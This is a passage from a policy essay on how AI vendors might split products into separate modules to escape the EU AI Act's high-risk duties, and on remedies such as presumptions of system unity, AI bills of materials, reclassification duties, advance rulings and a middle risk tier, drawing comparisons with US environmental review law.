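A purpose test would put two identical hiring tools in different tiers if only one vendor had written down why it divided the product, although both would pose the same risk to applicants. Without a further condition, it would also catch a vendor that deleted its scoring feature to escape the duties, even though legislators should welcome that change. It would miss the lending agents, since nobody divided anything. These are good reasons to consider motive only when deciding fines, as the Act's rules on wrongly claimed exemptions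 largely do.

### Presuming that connected parts are one system

A presumption starts from facts that are easy to observe, such as a shared contract, a joint price, a set-up guide or a regular exchange of data. It then requires the company to show that the parts are separate. The hiring vendor could do this for the scheduler, by showing that the scheduler sends nothing back to the search page, but not for the parser. Because the vendor already has the design documents, answering should take it much less work than an investigation would take an authority.

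New York's environmental law already applies presumptions of this kind to three types of action, which gives developers some certainty but still allows flexibility, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Critical Mineral Mining on Private Lands Environmental Impact Assessments*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks the Commission's draft in effect creates such a presumption for AI products marketed for almost any use, and warns that providers may find it hard to rebut.

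The same warning applies to connected parts. An office suite may contain dozens of AI functions, and its vendor should not have to explain why the grammar checker is separate from the hiring template. The presumption could apply only when at least one connected part handles information about individuals in a listed use. A small vendor with two products would then have at most one connection to explain. Companies with large product ranges would do most of the work, and they are best able to do it.

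The presumption has to apply to someone who knows about the connection. In the lending case, this is the bank, since the vendors may not know that their agents work together. For models, the presumption could apply when the first company supplies the second with money, hardware or unpublished weights. It would then not cover someone who downloads a published model. This protects open research but leaves a gap if the two companies coordinate secretly.

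A presumption and a joint-output test would probably work best together. The company would have to show that a part has no material influence on the decision. Showing that customers also buy the part separately would not be enough.

### The limits of the environmental comparison

The groups that challenged the four pipeline projects in court could use the company's own applications as evidence. A rejected job applicant has no similar documents to use, because the provider classifies its product in private. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act also gives people no right to sue under it, though they can sometimes rely on other laws. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on public authorities with limited staff. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 employees for all its work in late 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with 30 at METR, an independent evaluator that looks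 almost exclusively at the risks of the most advanced models acting as agents. An authority that small can rarely work out how a dozen modules interact, which is another reason to require the company to explain it.

Researchers have already tried to adapt environmental review to AI. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a "Human Impact Statement", based partly on California's environmental law. Companies would have to commit to accountability and non-discrimination as well as write the statement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) compares environmental impact statements with AI documentation, including assessments in China and Canada, and concludes that the AI versions inherited the environmental model's weaknesses but not its strengths.

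Wrongly combining parts also has more serious consequences under AI rules than in environmental review. An American agency that joins two road projects unnecessarily has to write a longer study, but a provider whose harmless module is treated as part of a high-risk system has to meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, or withdraw the product. That is a good reason to define an AI system's boundary more carefully than environmental law defines a project's.

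Courts often consider how close together the parts of a project are, but distance means little for software. Two modules on one server may be unrelated, and agents on different continents may exchange data all day. A test for AI would have to use data flow instead. Data flow is easy to track if someone keeps logs, and it shows more directly than distance whether one part affects another.

Software also changes more often than a road does. This makes a late correction more useful, since an authority that discovers after three years that a hiring tool was split can still protect every later applicant, whereas the pipeline ruling could not restore the forest. But frequent changes also make classifications go out of date. Unlike a road builder, a software vendor often leaves the final assembly to its customers.

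### Answering for parts that someone else controls

The Supreme Court faced a similar question about responsibility in *Seven County*, when it let a railway regulator leave out the effects of oil wells it did not regulate. Kranz and Perls note that the railway would be a common carrier, so it could not refuse particular kinds of freight. This gave the Court another reason not to require a study of how people would use the oil.

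Some AI companies resemble that railway more than others. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them. A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can block certain tasks and close accounts, and may be able to see from its logs that a customer is ranking job applicants. It is reasonable to hold the vendor responsible for more of what its customers do than the developer is for what people do with its weights.

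An actor can also use lack of control as an excuse. Days after the ruling, the US Interior Department approved a Montana coal mine's expansion and said it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because it had "no control" over the burning. Kranz and Perls criticise the assumption that such effects are "someone else's problem". Most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time, so perhaps nobody will study the combined harm.

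Each of the bank's vendors could make the same excuse, that the queue is somebody else's responsibility. Some suppliers are outside the AI Act's main categories. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that make the tools AI agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them.

People also disagree about who should be responsible for a general-purpose agent. *Boiling the Frog* argues that if a company's staff use one to filter job applications, "someone must be a high-risk AI provider", and it assigns those duties to the agent's provider. But if that provider consistently ruled out using the agent for hiring, the Act more likely assigns the duties to the employer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that a platform that can't predict its customers' uses has two sensible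 options. It can exclude sensitive uses both in its contracts and in the product, or it can design the product for the strictest risk tier it can foresee.

A fair division would make each actor responsible for the parts it chooses, and for harmful uses it can see and stop. The bank chose the four agents, so it should be responsible for the queue. The fraud agent's vendor should be responsible for the accuracy of the agent's warnings and tell the bank about known weaknesses. If the office agent finds and recruits other agents by itself, its provider should share responsibility, because the provider decides what the agent may connect to and could, for example, restrict it to an approved list when it handles loans. The fraud vendor could then ignore what it cannot control, as *Seven County* allowed the railway regulator to do, but only because the bank is responsible for the whole system.

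### Records that show how parts connect

None of these rules will work if nobody knows which parts were running together. An AI bill of materials could help. *AIGen* (2026) describes it as a machine-readable record of everything that goes into developing, training and running an AI system, and presents a tool that produces much of this record from software that developers already use. Automating the record matters most to small firms, which can't easily assign someone to keep it by hand.

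Manufacturers already keep comparable records. The EU's Digital Product Passport requires machine-readable data on a product's materials, repair and recycling, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026). The data must remain accessible for five to ten years after the product leaves the market. Ordinary software has had a standard form of parts list since 2018, but *TAIBOM* (2025) reports continuing concerns about how detailed such lists should be.

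To detect splitting, an authority needs to know how a system's parts connect. A list of parts might include the parser and the search page without mentioning that one feeds the other. Nannini and colleagues come closer when they say that an agent provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. For the hiring tool, the useful entry would be one line recording that the parser sends years of experience to the search page, which sorts applicants by it. Requiring such entries only for connections that affect people in a listed use would spare most modular software. These entries may also help engineers, who need to know what will break when they replace a module.

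The EU database could contain a shorter version. A provider registering an exempt module would name the other products it is designed to exchange data with, and say whether a related company sells them. A small vendor could fill in the extra field in a few minutes. The answer might reveal commercial partnerships, so authorities could keep it confidential. Legislators have just shortened the form, so they are unlikely to add to it soon. Gardhouse and colleagues propose more broadly that the AI Office or another central body pool information that companies already supply under the Act.

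### Reclassifying after changes

Records go out of date, so the rules would also need to require providers to check their classification when the product changes. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness limits, while the hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many doctors disagree.

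Ferrario suggests that a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its requirements, and the level at which it meets them. This is a clear standard for deciding when to repeat a full assessment, but it is too strict for deciding when to reconsider a risk tier. Taken literally, it could count a system as new even if the only change was an improvement in accuracy.

A narrower duty would apply when a product gains a new purpose, produces a new kind of output about people, or starts sending data to another system that affects them. Ordinary retraining and security repairs would not trigger it. The duty should apply however the change is made. Yew and colleagues point out that a company may change a model's behaviour through prompts instead of further training so that it can call the change minor, even if the effect is the same. For most updates, the provider would only have to answer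 whether any of the three changes had happened. Those answers would be easier to check if providers stated the intended purpose precisely enough to test, as Ferrario recommends. An authority can compare "sorts applicants by licence and experience" with the product, but "supports HR teams" is too vague to test.

The duty works less well for agents that change their behaviour without an update. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. For such agents, checking the logs periodically would be more useful than waiting for a new version.

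### Advance rulings and outside checks

A vendor that cannot tell whether its modules form one system could ask an authority before launching them. Tax authorities in many countries already give binding answers of this kind. The answer would protect a vendor that had described its product accurately, and publishing it without trade secrets would help other vendors with similar products.

Small firms would gain the most from binding answers, since they can least afford a long legal opinion or a failed launch. The EU has sandboxes, where companies can test systems under supervision, and a service desk for questions. But Nannini and colleagues found that the desk described its views on agents as "only preliminary" in early 2026. Binding answers would require more staff, and large companies could flood the authority with requests. A modest fee for large firms and a deadline for replies would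 reduce both problems. Without a deadline, a small vendor might run out of money while it waited.

Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent third parties to carry out risk assessments, because companies currently assess their own systems. An outside assessor is less likely to overlook a system that has been split to avoid the high-risk rules. But if this made the high-risk tier more expensive, companies would have a stronger reason to avoid it. Requiring outside checks only of the classification, and only for products with several connected parts in a listed use, would cost less and address splitting more directly.

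### Making the notch smaller

Another option is to narrow the gap in obligations between the high-risk tier and the tiers below it, so that developers gain less by splitting. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that below the high-risk tier, the Act mostly encourages companies to follow voluntary codes. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17% on top of development costs.

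American environmental review has more levels of scrutiny. About 1% of reviews are full impact statements, 5% are shorter assessments, and 94% rely on categorical exclusions, according to estimates in the Federation of American Scientists' *Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation*. AI law could have a middle tier like the shorter assessments, requiring a basic accuracy and bias test, reports of serious incidents, and a short public summary.

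Whether this would discourage splitting depends on how much the middle tier's duties cost. The table shows how many parts a developer could create and still save money, assuming, as before, that the full duties cost €200,000 a year and each extra product costs €30,000, and that every part falls in the middle tier.

| Yearly cost of the middle tier, per part | Most parts that still save money | Total cost with that many parts |
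|---|---|---|
| No middle tier | Seven | €180,000 |
| €5,000 | Six | €180,000 |
| €40,000 | Three | €180,000 |

A tier cheap enough for a small vendor hardly changes the incentive to split. Raising its price to €40,000 changes the incentive a good deal, but the maker of a harmless interview scheduler would have to pay that amount too. Lowering the cost of the full duties to €100,000, for example through ready-made tests and templates, would reduce the limit to four parts at no cost to makers of harmless products. The saving would have to come from cheaper ways of doing the same checks, or applicants would lose protection.

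It may be better to attach the middle tier to the combination. The hiring vendor would then do one short assessment of how the parser, licence check and search page work together, however many products it sold them as, and the scheduler would need none. Dividing the tool further would not reduce the cost. If the assessment cost €60,000, adding a ranker would raise the vendor's costs by €140,000 instead of €200,000. Adding the ranker would still create a notch, and there would be a new one at the bottom of the middle tier, so vendors would have two boundaries to argue about. But a mistake at either boundary would matter less to the vendor and to job applicants.
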